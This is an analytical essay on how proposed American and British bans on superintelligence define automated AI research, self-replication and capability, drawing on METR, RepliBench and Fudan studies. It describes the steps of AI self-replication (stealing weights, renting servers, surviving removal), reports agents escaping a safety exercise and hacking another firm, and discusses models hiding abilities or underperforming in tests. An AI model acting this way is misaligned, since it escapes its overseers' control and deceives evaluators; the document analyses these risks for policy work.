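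The bill lists a system's capacity to modify its own functions as a separate trait. This is closer to the literal meaning of self-improvement, but it is vague. An agent that starts a training run on a copy of itself may or may not be modifying "its own" functions, and an agent that writes notes to guide its later work is modifying them in a weak sense.

Schlangen's argument in Reason that the bill would outlaw current models depends on the word "automate", because the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen acknowledged that people could argue about whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly", but "automate" has no such qualifier.

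The wording of the trait supports a narrower reading. Courts usually try to interpret a statute so that no part of it is redundant. If automating a single step were enough, "greatly accelerate" would add very little, since AI can hardly accelerate research without taking over some of the steps. So "automate the process" may mean the whole process, and no company has said that its models can do that. The sponsors' press release would carry less weight in court than the text. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes the new department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That power also suggests that the sponsors expected some existing systems to have such capabilities and wanted a way to make those systems comply with the law.

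The narrower reading of "automate" probably wouldn't protect the leading models for long. By August, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision, and the share was growing quickly. The department's power to supervise repairs also doesn't make it lawful to possess the system during repairs. Schlangen's argument is therefore strong under the ordinary, loose meaning of "automate" and may only be premature under the strict one.

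Casar's November interview with the podcast *Machine Gods* did not settle which meaning is right. In the words Reason links to, Casar objected to letting recursive self-improvement "go unabated" before there is better control of the situation. That sounds like a temporary limit on a process, whereas the ban in S. 5493 is permanent and applies to any system with the trait, even one nobody is using for research.

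### The British wording

Automated AI research is the one accelerant that ministers must list under ControlAI's draft. Section 6 defines it as the goal of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent", and gives six kinds of work as examples.

| Limb | What the AI would do | An existing practice it touches |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Generate, select or refine hypotheses, architectures, training methods or experiments | Asking a model which experiment to run next |
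| (b) | Design, build, train, test or optimise AI systems or their components | Coding agents that write training software |
| (c) | Acquire or generate data or training signals | Models that write practice problems or mark another model's answers |
| (d) | Design or change feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms | Models that draft the marking scheme for another model's training |
| (e) | Manage or carry out research or engineering from end to end | Teams of agents that run a whole project |
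| (f) | Design, verify, make or test specialised AI hardware | Programs that lay out AI chips |

Limb (e) is closest to what most people imagine when they hear that AI is building AI. The other limbs cover work that would be routine in a laboratory where humans make all the major decisions. Limb (f) is furthest from the usual idea because it includes fabricating and packaging chips. It could cover a chipmaker that has never trained a language model, if its factory ran on adaptive software and the chips were primarily for AI.

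None of the limbs makes an exception for safety research. A project to have AI systems design tests for dangerous behaviour in other AI systems would come under limb (a), which mentions evaluation methods, and limb (b), which mentions testing. Under section 7, work on an accelerant counts as facilitating superintelligence, and an intention "to produce benefits of any kind" is no defence to the deliberate form of that offence. This omission matters a good deal because several AI companies hope to use AI for much of their safety research. An individual convicted of pursuing an accelerant could go to prison for life, and a company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

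Most of the limits on this offence come from the test of material autonomy. An AI system acts with material autonomy if it meets two conditions:

- it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research
- no human being has specified or approved those things "in advance of each material stage".

A model that suggests every experiment in a project lacks material autonomy if a researcher approves each stage before it begins. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers as "directing and reviewing" code instead of typing it, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude models now write more than 80% of the code the company merges. That practice could be lawful under section 6, as long as the engineers give their direction before the model does the work.

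The draft doesn't define "stage". Suppose an agent proposes 200 experiments on a Friday and a researcher approves the list. On Saturday the agent sees the early results, drops half of the experiments and designs 40 new ones. The agent has acted with material autonomy if the new batch is a material stage, but not if the whole project is one stage, because Friday's approval then covers everything. This difference matters more as agents become able to work longer without help.

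Section 6 also doesn't specify how carefully the human has to look. Section 5, on precursor skills, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6 does not. A defence lawyer could argue that Parliament left the phrase out on purpose, so that a manager who clicks "approve" every morning without reading anything keeps the company within the law. Repeating the words of section 5 would fix this. The draft also has a minor cross-reference error. The autonomy test in subsection (3) applies "for the purposes of subsection (3)", which must mean subsection (2).

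Despite these gaps, the British wording has the advantage that a developer can prepare to comply before training a model, without knowing how capable it will be. The company can decide who will approve what, write it down and keep the records. However, the accelerant offence does not cover a system that could automate research but is not doing so, and a thief who stole that system could put it to work within a day.

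### How much faster is "greatly"?

AI has sped up coding more visibly than any other part of AI research, so coding is a good test of the American adverb. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). If coding took half of research time and became ten times faster, the factor would be 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and a 12-month project would take 6.6 months.

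A company with that advantage over its rivals would probably say that AI had greatly accelerated its research, even though the AI in this example might be unable to think of a single experiment. Even if coding took no time, the factor could only reach 2, because the other half of the work would remain. Doubling the speed of that other half has a much larger effect. Combined with the tenfold gain in coding, it raises the factor to 1 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3.

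The formula assumes that a piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. But researchers can change how they work when coding takes less time, for instance by running a simulation instead of arguing about what it would show. Kwa (2026) used an economic model that allows for this. Kwa is a researcher at METR, and not all of his colleagues there agree with the analysis. In the model's simplest form, a researcher who spends a share β of the time on coding and produces *M* times as much code becomes *M*^β times as productive. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. If β is one half, an eightfold increase in code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive.

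Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that eight times the code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and when code takes almost no effort to get, people ask for things they would never have written by hand. In an earlier METR trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa thought these effects probably did not bring the productivity gain below two times, and estimated it at about 2.5 times.

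Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and speeding up the researchers does not speed up the computers. Kwa used a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that overall progress grows as (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. Under this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up research overall by only about 1.8 times, and the 1.8-fold gain in the coding example speeds it up by about 1.4 times. To double overall progress, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

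Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, did a similar calculation in reverse and got a larger number. Cotra started from the finding that capabilities were improving twice as fast. Part of that improvement comes from using more computation in training, which AI had not sped up, so methods must have been improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, researchers must have sped up by the square of that, between four and nine times. Better methods also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guessed that the true figure was now around ten. Kwa wrote four months earlier and used different data, which may explain some of the gap. The rest comes from differing assumptions, and a judge would have no obvious way to choose between them.

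### Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on the actual rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

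METR's main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

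METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

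Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it cut a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but reads the published charts as only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make. A regulator could see the rest, but a criminal trial would be more awkward because the defendant would own nearly all the evidence and would want to keep it out of open court.

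The public data also fit more than one explanation. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart with a sudden jump at one model, Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this also fit quite well. A jump followed by moderate acceleration might be due more to one unusually large model than to a self-improvement loop.

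The multiple also depends on the starting point chosen for the comparison. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had already accelerated in 2024, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it includes some of that faster progress. A statute that compared today with 2023 would probably produce a higher multiple from the same models.

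Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research shows how small the difference may be between a lawful company and an unlawful one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described a large speedup of its research from AI, though one still short of a doubling. In a confidential version, the company put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. If two were the boundary of a crime, a prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt which side of it the company was on.

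Neither surveys nor trials can easily measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. People are also bad at judging their own speed. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR trial in which programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. That trial randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) found that a repeat was missing the tasks where developers expected the most help from AI, as well as many of AI's keenest users. Its estimate of the speedup was therefore probably too low, and the problem would grow as the tools improved.

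Other studies test only what a model can do, without assessing the company, so they are closer to the American trait. METR's staff measure time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. But their latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Anthropic repeatedly tests its models on one such skill, making training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The test covers only engineering, though. That same April, Anthropic said in a passage quoted by Kwa that AI's help was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In the coding example, research judgement is part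 of the half of the work that kept the overall speedup below two times.

A court that wanted to know how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic would have several numbers to choose from.

| What became faster | By what factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer | 8 | Anthropic's count, second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' output, from coding tools alone | About 2.5 to 2.8 | Kwa's estimate from that count |
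| Research as a whole, from coding tools alone | 1.8 | Kwa, using Greenblatt's formula |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 | METR |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 | METR |
| Researchers' working speed | About 10 | Cotra's inference from a doubling of progress |
| Researchers' working speed, in their own opinion | About 12 | Informal reports from staff, according to Cotra |

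"The process of artificial intelligence research and development" probably means research as a whole, which would imply a speedup of between 1.4 and 1.9 times. But a prosecutor could reasonably argue that it means researchers' daily work, which they now do ten times as fast.

### Borrowing from the companies' own thresholds

The leading companies wrote thresholds for automated research into their voluntary safety policies before legislators took up the subject. Anthropic's threshold is defined purely as a rate, a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. In Cotra's paraphrase, the company has only to "observe or expect" the doubling, so the threshold can take effect before the acceleration has happened. That is useful in a safety policy but would be alarming in a criminal charge.

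The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The higher level, "Critical", is for recursive self-improvement. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research scientist, which is a capability, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

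The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had both kinds of threshold. One level was a substantial acceleration in AI progress over the rates of 2020 to 2024, such as a doubling. Another was the ability to fully automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI algorithms.

With progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, a company would almost reach Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's example, but would be far below OpenAI's factor of five. All three describe the point at which research by AI becomes dangerous, so a legislature has no single industry view to copy.

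Even a single company's threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic had looked at much of the same private data. Such a disagreement is tolerable when crossing the threshold leads to a new report and stronger safeguards, but it is harder to accept under S. 5493, which provides for prison sentences.

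These texts contain details that both bills lack. They specify a baseline period for comparison, and OpenAI's requires the acceleration to last. Anthropic's policy separates the effect of AI from that of extra computing power. Google DeepMind's automation level compares costs, so a system that could do a team's work only at a hundred times the price would not count. A drafter could borrow all of these details, but would have to replace wording that makes sense only inside one company, such as "any team at Google".

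### Three possible drafts

A capability version of the ban might read as follows.

> No person may possess an AI system that can complete at least 90% of the research tasks in Schedule 1 without human help, at no more than the cost of employing a qualified researcher.

This removes the doubt about "automate" by listing the tasks, including some that require judgement as well as code. But a developer could exceed the limit unintentionally. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. If Schedule 1 had contained only those tasks, a company continuing its usual development could have had a lawful model in the spring and an unlawful one by the summer.

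An activity version would control how people use the system.

> No developer may let an AI system set the aims, designs or methods of work meant to improve a frontier model unless a qualified employee has examined and approved them before each experiment that uses more than a prescribed amount of computation.

The word "examined" would exclude approval by a manager who clicks without reading, and the amount of computation replaces the undefined "material stage". That amount would also be easy to check, since companies already record what their computers run. Developers might respond by splitting a large experiment into many small ones, so the rule would need to add up the computation used in related experiments.

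A rate version would look at the results of the research.

> A developer must stop using AI systems in its research if, for six months, its models' scores on the index in Schedule 2 have improved at more than twice the average rate of 2024, unless it shows that most of the increase has other causes.

This comes closest to the danger Casar described, but it takes effect late, after six months of the acceleration it is meant to prevent. A new company has no 2024 scores to compare with. An established one could withhold its best models from the index or stop trying to do well on it. The exception for other causes also leaves a large gap, because faster progress is no less dangerous when it comes partly from more chips. Kwa calculated that if computing power grew eightfold while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast, although AI's own contribution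 would barely reach a factor of two.

The drafts would treat existing practices very differently.

| Practice | Capability version | Activity version | Rate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers direct and review code that an AI writes | Illegal only if the model passes the 90% mark | Legal, if the engineers set the design first | Legal until progress doubles |
| Agents run research projects with only high-level supervision | Illegal only if the model passes the 90% mark | Illegal, unless somebody approves each large experiment | Legal until progress doubles |
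| A hospital uses a model that passes the 90% mark to read scans | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| A program tunes training settings within limits that an engineer chose | Legal | Legal | Legal until progress doubles |
| A developer triples its computing power and uses no AI in research | Legal | Legal | Legal |

Only the capability version would apply to the hospital, which Casar presumably wouldn't want, since he hopes for medical breakthroughs. It is also the only version that would stop a company from keeping a system ready to automate research as soon as a rival does.

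For a skinny bill, the activity version looks the most workable. It would also limit how much AI could speed up research, by the same arithmetic as the coding example. AI cannot speed up human approval, so if approval takes a tenth as long as the research once took, research can never become more than ten times as fast. If approval takes a quarter as long, the limit is four times. A legislature could slow the loop by deciding how thorough each approval must be, without specifying how intelligent a model is or defining "greatly".

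## Defining autonomous self-replication

Copying looks easier to define than intelligence or the pace of research. A model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and the ordinary software that runs it. An engineer can check whether a second copy is running on another computer. Nobody has to choose which humans to compare the model with or decide what "greatly" means.

But a statute still has to settle how much of the work the system must do by itself. An AI system that spreads without help has to:

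- obtain its own weights
- find a computer that can run them, and pay for it or take it over
- start the copy
- keep the copy running when somebody tries to remove it.

A person could do any of these tasks for the system. The difficulty of each task also varies greatly between models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a system built on one can easily do the same. A system built on a closed model would have to get its weights out of the developer's protected servers. If the law applies only to systems that can break through that security, it may not cover open models at all. If downloading the weights is enough, the law may cover every open model that can operate a computer competently.

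The cost of running a copy depends on how long it has to last. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory, so it needs two AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, running the copy costs $20 for an afternoon and about $44,000 for a year. A system could pay for the afternoon with a small credit on somebody's account, but it would need an income to keep running for a year.

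It is also unclear what counts as a copy. Coding agents already start other agents to share their work. The new agents usually send their requests to the same model on the developer's servers, so no weights move and the developer can switch them all off. A ban on systems that "start copies of themselves" could outlaw this routine practice, unless it covered only copies whose weights are outside the developer's control. On the other hand, a ban limited to exact copies would miss a system that sends out a compressed version of itself or trains a smaller model to imitate it, and either could be dangerous.

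### The Beijing wording

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 drew a red line that covers inexact copies. Under it, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". A compressed copy therefore counts if it is about as capable as the original.

The phrase "approval and assistance" is harder to apply. Suppose a company tells an agent to install a copy of itself on a new server, and the agent does so without help. It had approval but no assistance. If the red line requires both, the agent has crossed it by doing simple system administration. If either is enough, an escaped system that rents a server from an unwitting salesperson has received assistance and so has not crossed the line.

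The phrase "able to" causes a further problem, because a model's skill at copying itself doesn't depend on whether anyone has approved. Approval limits what the system can do only if it is technically enforced, for example when a person holds the password to the server. A developer could therefore comply by improving its security and leaving the model unchanged, although the same weights would violate the prohibition on a badly protected computer.

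### What the two bills cover

Neither main bill appears to name self-replication. Reason and Roll Call do not list it among the precursor traits in S. 5493, and Sanders and Casar do not mention it in their summary.

A prosecutor would therefore have to use another trait. A system's capacity to modify its own functions is a poor fit, since an exact copy has the same functions as the original. Subverting shutdown, which is probably also a listed trait, fits better, because switching off one copy does little if another is running elsewhere. The prosecutor could also argue that replication "could lead to" superintelligence under the bill's general definition. Although copying doesn't make a model more intelligent, a thousand copies can do more research than one.

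The British bill does not list replication, although Pinsent Masons reported that its sponsor, Sobel, described superintelligence as "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down" when he presented the bill. Since the House of Lords decided *Pepper v Hart* in 1992, British courts have been able to consult what a bill's promoter told Parliament, but only if the statute is ambiguous and the statement is clear. Sobel was describing the danger in general terms, so a court probably wouldn't use his speech to add replication to the list.

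The precursor skills listed in ControlAI's draft cover parts of self-replication. A system that can break into networks might steal its own weights or take over a computer to run them. The skill of acquiring money covers income or credit "sufficient to acquire infrastructure", which would include rented servers. No listed skill covers starting the copy or keeping it running.

The British draft addresses human help more clearly than the Beijing red line does. Under the draft, a system still acts independently if a person's involvement is "limited to providing resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system". Suppose a system pays a stranger to show a passport to a cloud company, which then rents the system a server. Under the British draft, the system has acted independently because the stranger only followed its directions. Under the Beijing wording, the system had human assistance,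 and whether it crossed the line depends on how one reads "and".

Ministers could add replication to the list, with the approval of both Houses. They would first have to be satisfied that greater proficiency at it is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. Whether replication meets this test depends on which version they mean, because quite small models can already manage the simplest one.

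American legislators have mentioned self-replication mainly in proposals for research. S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, would give the energy secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would summarise test findings on subjects including "self-replication capabilities", according to the text on congress.wiki. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has proposed a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to research ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it, according to his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have Congress endorse similar research with the leading AI companies. It lists self-replication alongside self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation, and defines none of them. Researchers can work out the definitions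 later, but a prohibition would need them in advance so that people know what is banned.

### How two studies reached opposite answers

Researchers were testing for replication before legislators took an interest. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues at METR, then called ARC Evals, studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", by which they meant an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the outside world. They gave four AI agents 12 tasks related to this ability, and the agents completed only the easiest.

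In December 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced a very different result in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), software tools and told each to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy. Llama succeeded in 50% of its trials and Qwen in 90%. In 2025 the group extended the work to 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate, including one with only 14 billion parameters.

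Four months after the first Fudan paper, the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, by Black and colleagues, which concluded that the five leading models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The benchmark had 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing a copy and keeping it running. The models could rent servers and get weights out past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably.

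| What the system has to do | Pan and colleagues | RepliBench |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain its weights | The weights were already on the machine | Tested |
| Find and pay for computing | The researchers supplied the machine | Tested |
| Start a copy | Tested | Tested |
| Keep the copy running | Only in additional trials on avoiding shutdown | Tested |

The studies mostly differ over what counts as replication. Pan and colleagues concentrated on one part of the process, and the models in *RepliBench* had the most trouble with parts that the main Fudan trials left out, so both sets of results could easily be right. It is even unclear whether the Fudan trials crossed the Beijing red line. The systems made the copy without assistance, but they had explicit human approval because the researchers had told them to do it.

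A court could also misread the scores in *RepliBench*. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. But *RepliBench* counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt would pass half the time.

Suppose a system has that 6.7% chance at each of the four parts of replication. With one attempt at each part, its chance of completing the whole process is about 1 in 50,000. With ten attempts at each, it is about 1 in 16. Which figure is more realistic depends on the consequences of failure. A system might fail to rent a server nine times without anyone caring, but its first failed attempt to steal its weights could alert the security staff. A statute that bans a system "able to" replicate should therefore specify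 how many attempts the system gets.

These results are now out of date. By December 2025, the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put two models above 60% on its replication tests, although the Institute still thought an attempt in the real world was unlikely to succeed. Models have improved considerably since then. In the summer of 2026, the OpenAI agents that escaped from a safety exercise broke into another company's computers. Both abilities are useful for replication, but an agent can escape and break in while its weights stay on the developer's servers, so the incident doesn't show whether those agents could have set up a copy that would outlast a shutdown. A drafter should probably assume that the best current models can manage most of the process, and perhaps all of it.

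That makes the choice of definition urgent. If a system counts as self-replicating when it copies itself onto a computer that somebody else supplies, the ban would cover small open models that people already run at home. It would also be hard to justify under the British test for new precursor skills, since a model with 14 billion parameters is nowhere near superintelligence. If the system must do everything itself, including covering its own costs and surviving attempts to remove it, the ban would cover a much more serious danger. But whether a copy survives depends partly on who is trying to remove it, and the British definition of superintelligence has the same problem.

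### Permission in California's computer crime law

Legislators have dealt with self-replicating software before. Section 502 of the California Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer or network. A contaminant is a set of instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information "without the intent or permission of the owner of the information". The section's examples include viruses and worms, which it describes as "self-replicating or self-propagating". A program that secretly records passwords can be a contaminant even if it never copies itself.

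So the main test is permission, and copying is only one way a program can fail it. A company's update software may install itself on ten thousand office computers in a night, as a worm might, but the company wants it there. This test saves a court much of the technical argument, because a witness can usually say whether the owner agreed. In an AI law, it would protect the coding agent that starts helpers for its employer, and the agent that copies itself to a new server because the company asked.

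Some of the Californian wording would not transfer well to AI. A model's weights are numbers produced by training, and a defence lawyer could argue that they are not "instructions" and that nobody "designed" them to spread. The section also exempts acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment. This exemption is sensible for a technician who handles viruses at work, but an AI company's staff might also use it.

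The more important gaps come from relying on the owner's permission. Suppose a system built on an open model earns money honestly, rents a server and installs itself there. The model's licence allows anyone to copy the weights, and the cloud company has agreed to rent out the server, so every owner has given permission even though no one is in charge of the copy. A developer could also deliberately let its own model spread across rented servers. Section 502 protects people's computers and data from outsiders, so it does little when the owner is the one taking the risk.

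A capability ban would also apply earlier than section 502, which punishes introducing a contaminant but not merely keeping a virus on a disk. The ban would apply as soon as a developer had a system that could replicate, before it made any copies. An offence that required actual replication would be easier to prove, but by the time it applied, there might be copies that nobody could find. Because the system itself cannot be imprisoned, the law would have to punish whoever was running the original, even if that person had tried to contain it.

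An AI statute could still require permission but change who has to give it. Each copy would need approval from a named person who is legally responsible for it and able to switch it off. This would allow ordinary installation while still covering a system that rents its own server and a developer that lets its model spread with nobody in charge. The law could also require cloud companies to check that person's identity before starting a machine for an AI system. In 2025, *RepliBench* found that identity checks were among the hardest tasks for the models it tested, though a system could get past them by paying a stranger to show a passport.

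## When a system counts as having a capability

A statute that names a capability also needs words that connect it to a particular system, and both bills use several. The main ban in S. 5493, as Sanders and Casar summarise it, covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned abilities. The bill's precursor traits, as Reason quotes it, are those that "could lead to" superintelligence. ControlAI's British draft uses "can cause" in its definition of superintelligence and "designed to develop" in its main offence.

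The table applies five such phrases to an imaginary ban on AI that breaks into computer networks.

| Wording | What a prosecutor must prove | A system that falls inside |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for | The developer's purpose | A model trained to break into networks, even if it is bad at it |
| Exhibits | That the system has done it | A model that broke into a network during a recorded test |
| Can | That the system would do it in the right conditions | A model that fails in an hour but would succeed in a week |
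| Can easily be modified to exhibit | That somebody could make it do so with little effort | A model that needs an afternoon of extra training |
| Could lead to | That it might contribute to a later system that does it | A model that is good at writing software for training other models |

The phrases get broader down the table, except for "designed for". It covers failed attempts, which "exhibits" does not, but leaves out any ability the developer produced by accident.

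### What the developer intended

To prove that somebody designed a system for hacking, a prosecutor can use the training data, records of what the training rewarded, internal messages and advertisements. This evidence can exist before the system is finished. A developer also knows before training begins what the system is for, so "designed for" is the easiest of the five phrases to comply with.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 already makes it a crime, with a sentence of up to five years, to possess, create or distribute an AI tool for generating images of child sexual abuse. The bill behind the act defined such a tool as one "made or adapted" to create the images or help create them. A person who trains an ordinary image generator further on abuse images has adapted it. The company that made the original generator has not committed this offence, even if a user finds a prompt that gets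 past its filters.

Companies had trouble checking their ordinary generators for this ability because producing an abuse image is a crime even during a safety test. In November 2025 the government amended the bill so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run the tests. The testers check whether a model can produce the images, whereas the offence depends on what somebody made or adapted it to do. A ban on possessing dangerous AI would need a similar exemption, because otherwise anyone who tested a model and confirmed it was illegal would be breaking the law by having it.

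"Made or adapted" works well for these generators because nobody has a lawful reason to train one on abuse images. It works less well for hacking. Models get better at breaking into computers largely because developers train them to program better, and a company can truthfully say that better programming was its purpose. Security firms also want models that can find weaknesses to repair.

The British draft deals with this by adding a second offence, for recklessness. The deliberate offence covers activities "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill such as hacking. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI, given the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it a meaningful increase. Under the reckless offence, if a company's work resulted in such an improvement, whatever the work was for, a court presumes that there was a substantial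 risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped or taken more care.

### What the system does, and what it could do

"Exhibits" is the easiest wording to prove, because an investigator can run the system, record it breaking into a test network and show the recording to the court. But this wording rewards developers for not testing their models for hacking, since they then have no recordings. A model might also deliberately underperform when tested.

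The word "can" removes that advantage because it also covers untested abilities. But it is hard to apply, since a model's performance also depends on its prompts, tools, running time and any further training. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation".

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. The paper reviews published techniques and expresses the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques gave a gain of more than five, and some more than 20. With a gain of five, a model trained on 3 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained on 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, but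 the first model's official count would hardly change. The gains applied to particular tasks, though, so a technique that improved a model's mathematics might not improve its hacking.

Davidson and colleagues also found that the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $17 million. One percent of that is about $170,000, which thousands of companies could spend on improving a model they could never afford to build.

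Later work found the cost could be far lower. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $17 at the same rental price. The original model solved 8 of the 30 questions on a difficult American school mathematics exam. The newly trained model solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it continue reasoning each time it was about to stop.

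Those last two correct answers came from running time alone, which a user can increase without technical skill. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found the same effect in hacking. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance on simulated networks by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off. A court applying the word "can" would therefore need to know how long the system may run and how much the user may spend. Neither the sponsors' summary of S. 5493 nor the British draft sets a limit on either.

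Further training raises a different legal problem because it may either teach a model something new or reveal something it had already learned. A thousand problems is very little compared with the trillions of words in a model's original training data, so the Alibaba model had probably learned most of the mathematics already. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting was enough for multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered the ability to write code in the models that hid it best. Those models had the ability all along, but a lawyer could plausibly say either that they "could" write the code or that somebody had to modify them first. Under a statute that used only the word "can", the verdict might depend on which description the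 judge preferred.

### The model or the whole system

A model's score can depend a lot on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize foundation, is made of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The test's setup is the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and manages what it can look back at. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

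If a law banned any AI that scored above 90%, the same model could be legal with one setup and illegal with another. Legislators could avoid this by judging the model by its score with the best setup anyone has found. But then a company's model could become illegal because a stranger wrote better software for it. If they instead judged the whole system, including the setup, the stranger would have created the illegal system, and the company could keep selling the model, which is its most important part.

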